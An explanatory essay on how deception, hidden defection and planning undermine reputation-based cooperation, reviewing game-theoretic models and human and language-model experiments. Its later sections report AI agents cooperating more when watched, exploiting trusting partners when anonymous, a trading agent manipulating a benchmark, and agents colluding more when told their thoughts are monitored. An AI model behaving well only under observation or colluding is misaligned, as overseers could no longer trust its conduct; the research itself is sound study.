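# How deception, manipulation and strategic anticipation undermine reputation-based cooperation

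## How reputation sustains cooperation among strangers

In indirect reciprocity, one person helps another, and a third party who learns of it later helps the helper. In direct reciprocity, the same two individuals trade favours over time, and each can withhold the next favour from a cheat. This requires repeated meetings, whereas indirect reciprocity requires only that others learn how a person has behaved. Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, quotes a colleague's summary: "For direct reciprocity, you need a face; for indirect reciprocity, you need a name." Indirect reciprocity can therefore work in large populations where most pairs meet once, as buyers and sellers do on an auction site.

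Reputation-based cooperation can be exploited because it rewards whoever has a good reputation, which is usually but not always whoever behaved well. An agent that can get a good reputation with less sacrifice than helping requires has a reason to do so. It can behave well only when watched, use up a good reputation by behaving badly, slander a rival, or return under a new name. Which of these tactics benefit the agent, and when, depends on how the reputation mechanism works when agents are honest.

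### One round of the game

The standard model is the donation game. One player, the donor, may pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. With b = 5 and c = 1, two strangers who each get one turn as donor gain 4 apiece if both help and nothing if both refuse. But each saves 1 by refusing, whatever the other does, so in a single encounter refusing is the better choice for each player.

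Reputation penalizes that refusal later. Suppose A is the donor and B the recipient, and A either helps or refuses. Observability is the probability that an observer sees this act and that it affects A's reputation. The observer assesses A as good or bad by following an assessment rule, which many papers call a social norm. The observer then tells others through gossip, in the broad sense of any report about a third agent, including ratings and reviews. The listeners, or a platform acting for them, store the assessment under A's identity. Later, C, who has never met A, becomes A's potential donor and checks the record before deciding whether to help. If C is a discriminator, meaning that C helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one, A loses the benefit b because of the earlier refusal. Others may observe C's decision in turn, and the process starts again.

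### Image scoring and the condition q > c/b

Image scoring, the simplest assessment rule, raises a player's reputation for helping and lowers it for refusing, whoever the recipient is. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built the model from which most later work starts. They simulated 100 players, each born with a score of 0. In each generation the computer drew 125 random pairs of donor and recipient, which gave the average player 2.5 interactions and almost no chance of meeting the same partner twice. The donor gained a point for helping and lost one for refusing, with scores kept between −5 and +5. Each player had a strategy k and helped if the recipient's score was at least k, so a player with k = −5 helped everybody and one with k = 6 helped nobody. At the end of the generation, players left offspring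 in proportion to what they had earned. In a run that started from a random mix of strategies, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, the strategy k = 0, which helps anyone without a negative score, including newcomers, had taken over the whole population after 166 generations.

That run had no mutation. When Nowak and Sigmund let one offspring in a thousand adopt a random strategy and raised the number of pairs to 300, the population never settled. Discriminators drove out defectors, but then everyone had a good score, so players who helped indiscriminately earned exactly as much as discriminators and could multiply by chance. Once there were enough of these unconditional helpers to exploit, defectors came back, and discriminators drove them out again. Cooperation lasted much longer when the simulation contained no unconditional helpers.

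Two variants of the model are directly relevant to manipulation. In one, about ten random bystanders saw each interaction, and only they and the recipient updated the donor's score. Cooperative strategies then made up on average 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. In the other, players could also consider their own score and stop helping once it was high enough. When everyone could see every score, the most common strategy helped acceptable recipients only while its own score was below 1. With partial observation that threshold rose to 4, because a good deed that few people see improves a player's reputation less. Even in this very simple model, selection therefore favoured players who helped only until their reputation was good enough.

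A smaller version of the model shows when reputation is worth buying at all. Let a player be good if it helped on its last turn as donor and bad if it refused. A donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q, and gives an unknown recipient the benefit of the doubt. Now suppose that everyone else is a discriminator and the game is long. Refusing saves c. The bad reputation lasts until the player's next turn as donor, and since roles fall at random, the player can expect one turn as recipient before then. On that turn the donor knows about the refusal with probability q and withholds b. The expected loss is therefore qb, and helping pays if qb > c, or

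q > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold c/b is 0.2. If donors know a stranger's reputation 60% of the time, a stranger who refuses to help saves 1 but loses an expected 3 in later help. At 10%, the expected loss is only 0.5, so refusing leaves the defector better off. Nowak and Sigmund point out that this resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, by which natural selection favours helping a relative if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b, with the probability of knowing someone's reputation in place of relatedness.

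Cooperation is harder to sustain in shorter games, because discriminators can resist defectors only if the average number of rounds exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the same b and c, this is 1.5 rounds when everyone's reputation is known, 9 rounds at q = 0.25 and 41 rounds at q = 0.21, so a system with q just above the threshold works only among agents that stay for many rounds. In a long game that includes unconditional helpers, defectors can also invade if the discriminators' share of the population drops below about c/(bq), which is one fifth at q = 1 and two fifths at q = 0.5.

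People do seem to play roughly this way. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) reviews experiments in which many players gave money to strangers who could never return it, and gave more to those with a record of giving. It is less clear whether generosity left players better off. In one series of experiments, the players who gave more received more gifts but ended slightly poorer. In another, the generous players ended up richest, but only after about a dozen rounds. The review suggests that the difference may be due to the longer game or to the fuller histories that players in the second experiment could see. The first explanation would fit the condition on the number of rounds.

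### Justified refusals

Image scoring is flawed because it lowers a discriminator's score for refusing to help a defector. At q = 0.6, the discriminator saves 1 by refusing but loses an expected 3, the same as for refusing a blameless recipient. Whenever q exceeds c/b and most others are discriminators, a player does best by helping everyone, including defectors. The condition that makes cooperation profitable therefore also discourages players from refusing defectors, and without those refusals the defectors return.

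The obvious fix is to excuse a refusal when the recipient deserved it. Sigmund credits this idea to his own work with Nowak, a 2001 paper by Leimar and Hammerstein, and a 2003 paper by Panchanathan and Boyd. But an observer then needs to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did. That reputation depends on whom the recipient helped or refused earlier, and on the reputations of those people in turn. Sigmund doubts that people ordinarily know this much about one another.

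The repair can also be written in more than one way. In *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) compare the rules theorists study most and prove that reputations under each settle to a unique stable level. The table below gives the verdicts under four of these rules. Its last two columns give solutions to the paper's equations for a population consisting only of discriminators, in which 1% of intended help fails and 1% of assessments are reversed. Under public assessment everyone holds the same opinion of a player, while under private assessment each observer holds their own.

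| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Players in good standing, public | Players in good standing, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | 34% | 34% |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | 98% | 88% |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | 98% | 50% |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | 34% | 1% |

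The public column shows that reputations depend heavily on whether a norm excuses justified refusals. The population contains no defectors, yet under image scoring two thirds of its members have a bad reputation. A single error can cause this spread, because a player who accidentally refuses becomes bad, the next discriminator refuses that player and becomes bad too, and so on. Shunning does no better, since anyone who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whether or not they help. Under simple standing and stern judging, the spread stops at the first justified refusal. Morsky and colleagues summarise the later literature as finding that image scoring leads to a population of defectors. That is a much worse outcome than the cycles of 1998, and errors probably explain the difference, because the 1998 simulations had none.

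Simple standing and stern judging belong to a family known as the leading eight. A rule that considers the donor's act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's previous reputation must cover eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule can be combined with various ways of acting. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched these combinations in the 2000s and found eight that produce near-complete cooperation and are evolutionarily stable, meaning that once such a strategy is common, no rare alternative can displace it by earning more. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what the eight have in common. Good players help good players and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good player may refuse a bad one without penalty, and a bad player can recover by helping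 a good one. The verdict can vary in only three cases, when a good donor helps a bad recipient, when a bad donor helps a bad recipient and when a bad donor refuses one, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. Image scoring and shunning are not among them because both penalise justified refusals. Glynatsi and colleagues find human behaviour largely consistent with these principles but call the evidence mixed on whether people accept justified refusals as justified.

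### When observers disagree

The result that the leading eight are stable assumes public assessment, in which everyone learns the same thing and draws the same conclusion, errors included. Private assessment is more realistic when each person sees only a fraction of what goes on, but excusing justified refusals then causes problems, because people can disagree about which refusals were justified.

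Suppose A and E believe that B is bad, but D still thinks B is good because D missed or misread B's latest unjustified refusal. A then refuses B in good faith. D considers the refusal unjustified and marks A as bad, while E considers it justified and marks A as good. D and E now disagree about A because they disagreed about B, even though they saw the same act and apply the same rule. They will also disagree about the next discriminator who deals with A in front of them.

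Under stern judging, observers who disagree about a recipient also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses that recipient, so each disagreement leads to more. In the equations of Morsky and colleagues, any error rate above zero leaves exactly half of a population of discriminators in good standing, and two observers agree about a given player no more often than chance. Simple standing does better because an observer who thinks the recipient is bad approves of the donor whether or not the donor helps. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so disagreements about the recipient cannot affect it, which partly makes up for its flaw.

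A community that wants to excuse justified refusals to help needs a way to keep its members' opinions of one another aligned. Nowak and Sigmund wrote in 2005 that gossip might do this, but that players can also use it to spread false rumours and manipulate one another. A central record would also keep opinions aligned, but anyone able to alter it could change everyone's opinion at once.

### What the models set aside

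The zoologist Richard Alexander, whose work gave indirect reciprocity its name, included deception in his account from the start. *The Biology of Moral Systems* (Alexander, 1987) describes indirect reciprocity as a matter of reputation and status, with everyone in a group constantly assessing everyone else. It also sets out an escalating sequence of deception and detection. One individual pretends to have helped another, and an onlooker rewards him. A more observant onlooker sees through the pretence and refuses. A better cheat fools that onlooker, an even more observant one catches him, and so on, through learning, evolution or both.

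Alexander also thought a clever player would display generosity when it requires little of the giver and helps the recipient a lot, then later collect help from people who merely watched. The player would hide its motives, ideally even from itself, because sincere falsehood is harder to detect than deliberate lying. He thought the "sneaky cheater", who consciously serves himself while posing as an altruist, can succeed for a time but loses heavily when discovered, partly because whoever exposes him earns good will. That last claim about incentives could be tested, but Alexander offered no model or measurements. His argument gives reasons to expect a contest between deceivers and detectors, but no way to tell who wins or how much cooperation survives.

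Nowak and Sigmund took up Alexander's idea in 1998 and, like him, observed that indirect reciprocity presupposes rather sophisticated players and is therefore likely to be affected by "anticipation, planning, deception, and manipulation". They suspected that such politicking had been a major force in shaping human intelligence. But they left it out of their analysis because, they argued, understanding the basic mechanisms requires studying drastically simplified models.

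This was a sensible research strategy, and it produced the condition q > c/b, but it also fixed the meaning of "stable" in the later literature. The 1998 model represents each player as a number k, so players cannot lie, tell whether anyone is watching, or change their names. Later work on public assessment has a similar limit. Glynatsi and colleagues explain that individuals do not control how reputations are updated, so it is enough to test a norm against mutants that act differently. A norm that passes this test is safe against players who help too much or too little, but the test leaves out players who interfere with observation, gossip or the record.

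### The attack each step admits

Putting those players back in means going through the process again and asking what each step takes for granted.

| Step | What cooperation relies on | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Donors who have helped will go on helping | Build a good reputation cheaply, then spend it on a profitable refusal |
| Observation | Conduct in front of witnesses resembles conduct without them | Help only when someone is watching |
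| Assessment | Verdicts track how cooperative a player is | Predict the verdict, and choose selfish acts that the rule excuses |
| Transmission | Reports are true | Slander rivals and praise accomplices |
| Storage under an identity | Each agent has one record, and it is genuine | Forge the record, drop a bad identity for a new one (whitewashing), or run many identities that vouch for each other (a Sybil attack) |
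| The next partner's decision | Strangers without a record deserve a chance | Arrive as a stranger and collect the help |

Several of these attacks lower q only for the attacker. With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.6 again, a player who hides more than two thirds of its refusals lowers its chance of exposure below the threshold of 0.2. Refusing then becomes profitable for that player, even though the population as a whole is well above the threshold. A player who takes a new name has no chance of exposure until its next refusal comes to light. With slander, by contrast, donors consult reputations as often as before but turn away some players who did help, so honest players get less in return for helping.

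Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1998 that wherever indirect reciprocity works at all, discriminators who trust unknown recipients outcompete those who are more wary. Selection in their model thus favours the trust that whitewashers exploit (last row of the table). This trust is safe in the model only because nobody can change identity.

Software agents can easily discard a name. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, stress that developers can duplicate AI systems at will and that deployers can create or destroy agents remotely, and they expect such agents to get little trust by default. They recommend unique agent identifiers as a foundation for reputation systems, along with monitoring of agents' behaviour. They also warn that a deployer may claim to run one kind of agent while running another, in which case even a genuine record describes the wrong system.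 In the evolutionary models, a new trick has to appear by mutation and spread over generations, whereas an agent that can reason about a rating rule can look for weaknesses in it before its first transaction, and an agent that learns can find them by trial. Hammond and colleagues cite a trading agent, trained only to maximise profit, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading the rest of the market. Because software can be copied, a cautious partner could in principle run an agent's code on test cases before dealing with it, which is impossible with people. Hammond and colleagues note, however, that nobody has yet studied this among strategic agents in real use.

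## Cooperating only when observed

The condition q > c/b applies to a model in which every act is equally visible, but in practice an agent can often tell whether anyone is watching. A contractor knows which parts of a job the client will inspect, and a seller can guess which customers write reviews. Such an agent can help in front of witnesses, refuse when there are none, and still collect most of the rewards of a good reputation. Whether this strategy yields more than honesty depends on how often hidden refusals are discovered and, less obviously, how long a bad reputation lasts.

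### Honest and hypocritical players

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, built this knowledge into the donation game. Each interaction is public with probability p and private otherwise, and the donor knows which it is before acting. Observers see every public act, but they see a private act only with probability q (so q here is narrower than in the condition above). The average observability of an act is therefore

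q̄ = p + (1 − p)q.

If nobody sees an act, the donor's reputation does not change. Everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad, so the disagreements that come with private assessment do not arise.

A player's strategy is written as four letters, with C for helping and D for refusing, that give its action towards a good recipient in public, a bad recipient in public, a good recipient in private and a bad recipient in private, in that order. The honest player, CDCD, is a discriminator both in public and in private. The hypocrite, CDDD, is a discriminator in public but refuses everybody in private. Of the 16 possible strategies, DDDD, which never helps, is evolutionarily stable under every assessment rule. The remaining question is when the honest player or the hypocrite is also stable.

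Suppose everyone is honest, and a donor in good standing meets a good recipient in private. Helping costs c. Refusing saves c, but with probability q somebody sees it and the donor's reputation turns bad. Other donors then refuse the offender, who loses b on each turn as recipient. To recover, the offender has to help a good recipient in front of a witness. Any given act has a witness with probability q̄, so recovery takes 1/q̄ turns on average, and the offender misses about that many benefits while waiting. The expected loss is qb/q̄, and private help pays if this exceeds c, which gives

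b/c > q̄/q.

In a population of hypocrites a bad reputation costs less, because nobody helps in private anyway. The offender loses b only on the fraction p of its turns as recipient that are public. On the other hand, a public refusal is certain to have witnesses. The expected loss from refusing in public is therefore pb/q̄, and the hypocrite's public help pays if

b/c > q̄/p.

The table applies both conditions to three cases, with b = 5 and c = 1 for the expected loss.

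| Public share p | Chance q of seeing a private act | Average observability q̄ | Expected loss from a private refusal among honest players | Honesty needs b/c above | Hypocrisy needs b/c above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 8.2 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 4.2 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 1.79 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

With b/c = 5 and four fifths of interactions in public, honesty fails when private interactions are observed with probability q = 0.1, because a private refusal saves 1 and loses only 0.61. Honesty holds once q exceeds 1/6, as it does at q = 0.2. Average observability rises only from 82% to 84% between q = 0.1 and q = 0.2, so a high overall rate of observation is poor evidence that private conduct is honest.

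More surprisingly, honesty is now stable in the last row, where private acts are as well hidden as in the first row and far fewer interactions are public. When public interactions are common, an offender can repair its reputation in little more than one turn, but when they are rare, it has to wait three or four turns for a witness. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore predict that people will stop helping in private when private acts are both hard to see and rare.

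### Why meeting the condition may not be enough

A population that satisfies the honest condition can still consist of hypocrites. If observers apply simple standing to public and private acts alike, an honest newcomer among hypocrites gives up c to help in private, but the reputation this protects is worth only pb/q̄ instead of b/q̄. Private help benefits the newcomer only if qpb/q̄ > c, a stricter condition than in an honest population. At p = 0.8 and b/c = 5, hypocrisy stays stable until q reaches about 0.21, so between 0.17 and 0.21 either type of player can keep the other out. Rarer public interactions make honesty easier to sustain, but they also make hypocrisy very hard to displace. At p = 0.2, both are stable at almost every q from 0.05 upwards.

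Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated evolution under this assessment rule at four combinations of p and q, with 3% of reputations assigned wrongly, and the outcomes matched the analysis. Where several types of player are stable, they focus on the most cooperative one because they argue that competition or movement between groups would favour it. That may be right for human societies over long periods, but it is a weaker reason for optimism about a single marketplace where most players are already hypocrites.

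Hypocrites also survive under more assessment rules than honest players do. Observers in the model may judge public and private acts by different standards, which gives 256 possible rules. Of these, 48 can stabilise hypocrites and 9 can stabilise honest players. Both types need observers to judge public acts by simple standing, stern judging or shunning. Honest players also need observers to judge private acts by one of these three standards, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules. Hypocrites can be stable under any of the 16 ways of judging private acts, at least for some values of p and q, which gives 3 × 16 = 48 rules. A community with no settled view of private conduct can therefore sustain hypocrisy but not honesty.

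When helping creates little surplus, even hypocrisy can be unstable. With p = q = 0.3, observers see 51% of all acts and both thresholds equal 1.7, so at b/c = 1.5 only players who never help are stable. Hypocrites have too few public partners for a good reputation to justify the help it requires, and honest players face offenders who regain a good reputation too quickly.

The honest condition is nevertheless milder than the one in the 1998 model, where cooperation required b/c > 1/q. At q = 0.1 that means a ratio of 10, compared with 8.2 or 2.8 in the table. In the older model an observer is always present and the donor's reputation always changes, but a later partner may not know it. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) extended this ignorance to observers, who may not know the recipient's reputation when they judge the donor. If the donor and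 observer are either both informed or both uninformed, cooperation still requires the chance of knowing a reputation to exceed c/b. In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, by contrast, the lack of a witness also hurts offenders, because nobody sees them try to make amends.

In the extreme case where every interaction is private, q̄ = q and honesty needs only b > c, however small q is. This is hard to believe of any real system. At q = 0.01, an offender is caught once in a hundred refusals but then waits a hundred turns to recover. That deters an agent that expects to stay for hundreds of turns, but has little effect on one that will leave after ten. The formula assumes a very long game, and its advantage over the 1998 condition depends on that assumption.

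Ohtsuki and colleagues admit that "honest" may be too generous a name for CDCD. It looks like the more moral strategy, but it is stable only where helping in private benefits the helper on average. An agent that follows it because of that incentive would become a hypocrite once q fell far enough.

### When an undiscovered cheat passes for good conduct

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, reached a stricter condition. They started from populations that follow one of the leading eight and let players cheat, meaning that with probability p_ch a player refuses regardless of the recipient's reputation and hopes to get away with it. The probability of discovery is p_dis. They then checked whether a mutant who cheats slightly more than everyone else earns more. An honest population resists such mutants only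 if

b × p_dis > c.

This condition has the same form as q > c/b, except that q is the chance of discovering a cheat instead of the chance of knowing someone's reputation. When b/c = 2, others have to discover at least half of all cheats.

The required chance of discovery rises once some players are cheating. For four of the leading eight norms, it must exceed c/[b(1 − p_ch)], where p_ch is the share of acts that are cheats. The factor 1 − p_ch appears because cheaters refuse to help good recipients too. If 20% of acts are cheats, a good reputation brings help only 80% of the time, so its expected benefit is 0.8b instead of b. At b/c = 2, the required chance of discovery then rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

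The other four rules have slightly different formulas. The three groups differ in how a donor with a bad reputation can recover when the recipient also has a bad reputation. The table gives the required chance of discovery at b/c = 2, using the formulas Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta derive for players who never refuse by accident.

| A bad donor facing a bad recipient | Number of rules | No cheating yet | 20% of acts are cheats | 50% of acts are cheats |
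|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers by helping | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Recovers by refusing | 4 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| Stays bad either way | 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The two strictest rules resist cheats best. Under these rules, an exposed cheat has no chance to recover its reputation when it meets another bad player. Such encounters become more common as cheating spreads, so a bad reputation lasts longer. Accidental refusals make it easier for cheats to invade under the other six rules but have almost no effect under these two.

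Because the threshold rises with cheating, a population that can resist a few cheats may be unable to resist many. Suppose b/c = 2, the population follows one of the four rules in the middle row, and others discover 55% of cheats. If fewer than about 9% of acts are cheats, players who cheat less than average do better, and cheating dies out. Above that level, players who cheat more than average do better, and cheating grows until nobody helps. A temporary lapse in monitoring could push cheating above that level, and restoring the old level of monitoring would not bring cooperation back.

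The two models reach different conclusions about how dangerous hidden acts are because they treat an unnoticed refusal differently. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, it leaves the donor's reputation unchanged, so a bad player stays bad until somebody sees it do something good. In Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's model, observers judge a player whose cheating goes undiscovered as if it had acted properly, so a bad player can refuse a good recipient, escape discovery and gain a good reputation. A player caught cheating loses about one benefit, since its next turn as donor will probably restore its good reputation.

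How a system treats unseen acts can determine whether honesty is stable. Let b = 5 and c = 1, make every interaction private, and let others find out about a tenth of refusals. If unseen acts change nothing, an offender expects to lose 0.1 × 5 × 10 = 5, which is more than c, so honesty is stable. If undiscovered cheats pass for good conduct, the expected loss is only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and honesty collapses. Real systems can resemble either case. A marketplace that counts every sale without a complaint as a success gives credit for undiscovered cheating, whereas one that changes a seller's score only when a buyer leaves a rating does not. Under the second design, however, an honest seller whose customers leave no ratings gains no reputation for good service.

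### People with visible and hidden records

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta mention the Yámana of Patagonia, who shared food even with non-relatives and punished those who did not. Some reportedly cheated when discovery was unlikely, for instance when the prey was easy to hide. Laboratory experiments can measure how far people behave this way, because the experimenter can hide one person's record while keeping everything else the same.

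*Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2009) reports on five sessions in Zurich with 16 students each. In each of 80 periods, the computer paired the students at random and made one of each pair the donor, who could spend 6 points to give the other 15. Each student had a score showing how often they had helped in their last five turns as donor. The score was public for one half of the experiment and private for the other, and students knew this from the start. Donors saw the other student's score if it was public and otherwise learned only that it was private.

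When the recipient had a public score, donors helped 74% of the time if their own score was public and 37% if it was private. When the recipient's score was private, they helped 69% and 32% of the time, respectively. The gap appeared in all five sessions. Since the same students played both roles, the gap cannot come from generous people happening to have public scores.

Students differed a great deal. Twenty of the 80 never helped while their score was private but did so several times while it was public, which is close to CDDD. Including them, 43 students at least doubled their rate of helping when their score was public. About a fifth helped no more in public than in private. The most profitable score was four out of five, because the fifth act of help cost more than it brought in, and students with public scores became less likely to help once they were above four. Engelmann and Fischbacher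 connect such behaviour with Leimar and Hammerstein's 2001 warning that players who help only to keep their own score high enough could take over a population of players who look only at the recipient's score.

Private acts in this experiment never became public, so q was effectively zero and no benefit-to-cost ratio could have made private help profitable. Donors still helped privately about a third of the time, and more often when the recipient had a better score. Engelmann and Fischbacher take this as evidence that some people reward good conduct without expecting anything back. They acknowledge that some students may also have wanted to look good to the experimenters, who could see every decision.

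Students who were strongly influenced by whether their own score was visible, and paid little attention to the recipient's, earned 1.23 times their session's average. Students who rewarded good recipients and changed their behaviour little or not at all in private earned 0.69 times the average. If earnings determined who reproduced, or whom others imitated, the strategic students would soon replace the reciprocal ones. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that reciprocal players might survive if donors had more information and could recognise a justified refusal. This would help reciprocal players while their scores were public, but strategic players could still save money by refusing to give in the private half, when nobody sees their refusals.

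A subtler experiment left everyone's conduct visible and removed only its link to later rewards. In *Strategic investment in reputation*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004) had 120 German students, in 20 groups of six, play two games under two pseudonyms each. In the public goods game, each student could put €1.25 into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among all six. Each contribution returned only a third of its value to the contributor, so keeping the money was always more profitable in that round. In the helping game, a donor could pay €1.25 to give another student €2, after seeing what that student had done earlier under the first pseudonym. Donors never saw what students had done under the second pseudonym, which was used only in the public goods game.

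After ten practice rounds, half the groups played ten public goods rounds under the name that donors would see, then five under the other name. They contributed 63.0% and 43.7% of the time, respectively. The remaining groups played in the opposite order and contributed 66.0% of the time under the name donors would see and 48.2% under the other. Cooperation recovered when the linked name came back, so fatigue or growing distrust cannot explain the difference. The experimenters had each student connect a decision box with a cable picked from a knotted bunch, to convince the students that nobody could trace a pseudonym to a person.

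Players under the second name could still watch one another by name within the public goods game, but they escaped the later refusal of help. This fits the models, in which a witness matters only because future partners will act on what the witness saw. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes similar results when the money leaves the group. Students gave far less to UNICEF when the other players would not learn of it, and invested less in a newspaper advertisement about climate protection when they were anonymous.

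These experiments compare records that partners will see with records they will never see. They show that many people behave differently in the two cases, but they do not locate the threshold between honesty and hypocrisy. Finding it would require varying how often private acts come to light, a test that Ohtsuki and colleagues called for.

### Do artificial agents respond to being watched?

Researchers can run versions of these games with language models by describing the rules in a prompt and recording the model's choice. The closest counterpart to the human experiments is *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which tested five small open-weight models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time and each earns more by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate. The prompt gave the partner's reputation score, from −5 to +5. In half the trials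 it also stated that the model's choice would be recorded for future opponents to see, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous.

Three of the five models were reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the choice was public than when it was anonymous. The gap was 3.9 points for the other two, which were trained mainly to follow instructions, and at some partner scores these two cooperated more when the choice was anonymous. The gap for the Zurich students was 37 points. When the choice was anonymous, the reasoning models also sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit very trustworthy partners once there is no reputation to lose, though they call the deviation small.

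Each trial ended after one round, so the models never played against the future opponents. The experiment therefore measured how the models responded to a sentence about observation, and they could not learn whether hypocrisy would benefit them. The models were also much smaller than those that companies typically deploy as agents, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of its size in more capable systems.

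In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used larger models (GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) and a longer game. Groups of ten agents played ten rounds of a public goods game in which each token contributed returned 0.3 tokens to the contributor. After each round, agents saw either each individual's contribution or only the group average. Without intervention, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round, and showing individual contributions offset essentially all of that decline. But showing them makes each agent's contributions visible to the others and also gives each agent much more information about what the others do. An agent that simply copies generous neighbours could produce the same result without any concern for its own reputation.

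The same difficulty affects Hu and colleagues' most striking finding. GPT-4.1 usually behaved opportunistically, but it gave more than it expected others to give when contributions were public and two of the ten players were bots programmed to contribute everything. They call this a "chameleon" strategy and interpret it as compliance under scrutiny. That may be right, but the model would behave much the same way if it were conforming to the bots' visible example. *SODE* avoids this problem by keeping the information about the partner constant and changing only what the model is told about its own record.

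Hiding information does not always reduce cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports mixed effects when language-model agents were denied information about peers and public results. Hiding this information can relieve competitive pressure on some models while depriving others of signals they use to coordinate. However, these agents gave up nothing by helping, so they had no reason to help only when observed.

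A warning about oversight can also have little effect. In market simulations for *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), researchers told agents that their behaviour, their thoughts or both would be monitored. The warnings generally made collusion only marginally less severe, and agents implicitly prompted to collude did so significantly more when told that their thoughts were being monitored. In these simulations, cooperation between the agents is the misconduct, and the overseer never trades with them. In the reputation models, a witness deters defection because later partners withhold help from defectors. An agent that expects no such loss has little reason to behave differently when observed.

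## Planning ahead and predicting others' judgments

An agent that refuses to help saves c immediately but loses help it would have received in later rounds. Whether a good reputation is worth protecting therefore depends on how much the agent cares about those rounds and how well it can predict observers' judgments of its behaviour. Players in most evolutionary models neither plan for later rounds nor predict these judgments. An agent that plans can see why cooperation benefits it and also when that benefit will end.

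### Open-ended games and known endings

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the donation game in which everyone alternates between donor and recipient and no two agents meet twice. An agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, with γ between 0 and 1. A low γ can mean that the agent is impatient or that the game may well stop before the next round.

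Suppose that everyone sees every act, and that donors help only recipients who have never refused anyone. A donor with a clean record who helps now and keeps helping pays c, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. The total is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets nothing now and nothing later. Helping is at least as good if

γ ≥ c/b.

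This condition has the same form as q > c/b, but the obstacle to cooperation is delay rather than ignorance. If b = 5 and c = 1, an agent will cooperate even if it values the next round only a fifth as much as the present one.

A known last round removes this incentive. In that round the donor has no future help to lose, so it refuses. The donor in the round before knows that the last donor will refuse whatever happens, so it refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove that universal refusal is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no agent would gain by deviating at any point in the game. This holds even with perfect public records and however many rounds the game has. A game of exactly 1,000 rounds therefore cannot sustain cooperation, although a game with a 10% chance of stopping after each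 round can, even though it lasts only ten rounds on average.

However, cooperation unravels only if everyone follows this argument. If its partners keep helping anyone with a clean record, an agent that knows the end date does best by helping until its final turn as donor, because if it refused earlier it would lose b in the next round. A fixed end therefore damages cooperation most among agents that expect one another to reason backwards.

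Zhu and colleagues also consider an endless game in which only the recipient sees what the donor did. Cooperation fails because no one else witnesses the donor's action, but it returns at γ ≥ c/b if recipients publish truthful reports. The recipient's payoff does not depend on what it reports, so it neither gains nor loses by being honest. The strategy in their proof has the same flaw as image scoring, because it makes no exception for justified refusals.

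To see whether artificial agents reason this way, Zhu and colleagues had eight language models from 2024 and 2025 play the game. In the endless game without reports, where helping cannot benefit the donor, all four reasoning models and two of the four chat models always refused. The other two chat models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, helped 36% and 8% of the time. Once recipients could publish messages about donors, the reasoning models helped 85% of the time on average and the chat models 87%, with wide variation within each group. When the prompt announced a fixed number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused even though recipients could still publish messages, but some chat models still helped often. In the endless game, cooperation generally rose with γ, especially among reasoning models.

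The two kinds of model thus differed mainly when cooperation did not benefit the donor. A chat model that helps in the last round is making a mistake by the standards of the game, but its partners can rely on it near the end, when they cannot rely on a model that reasons correctly. The prompts described every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, so the experiment shows that these models can work out the incentive, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without that description. The endless game was also endless only in the prompt, since the scores imply that each agent made just four decisions as donor.

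### What a reputation is worth

The same calculation gives the value of a clean record. Just after a donor has acted, it can look forward to receiving b in the next round, paying c in the one after, and so on, which is worth

V = γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = γ(b − γc)/(1 − γ²).

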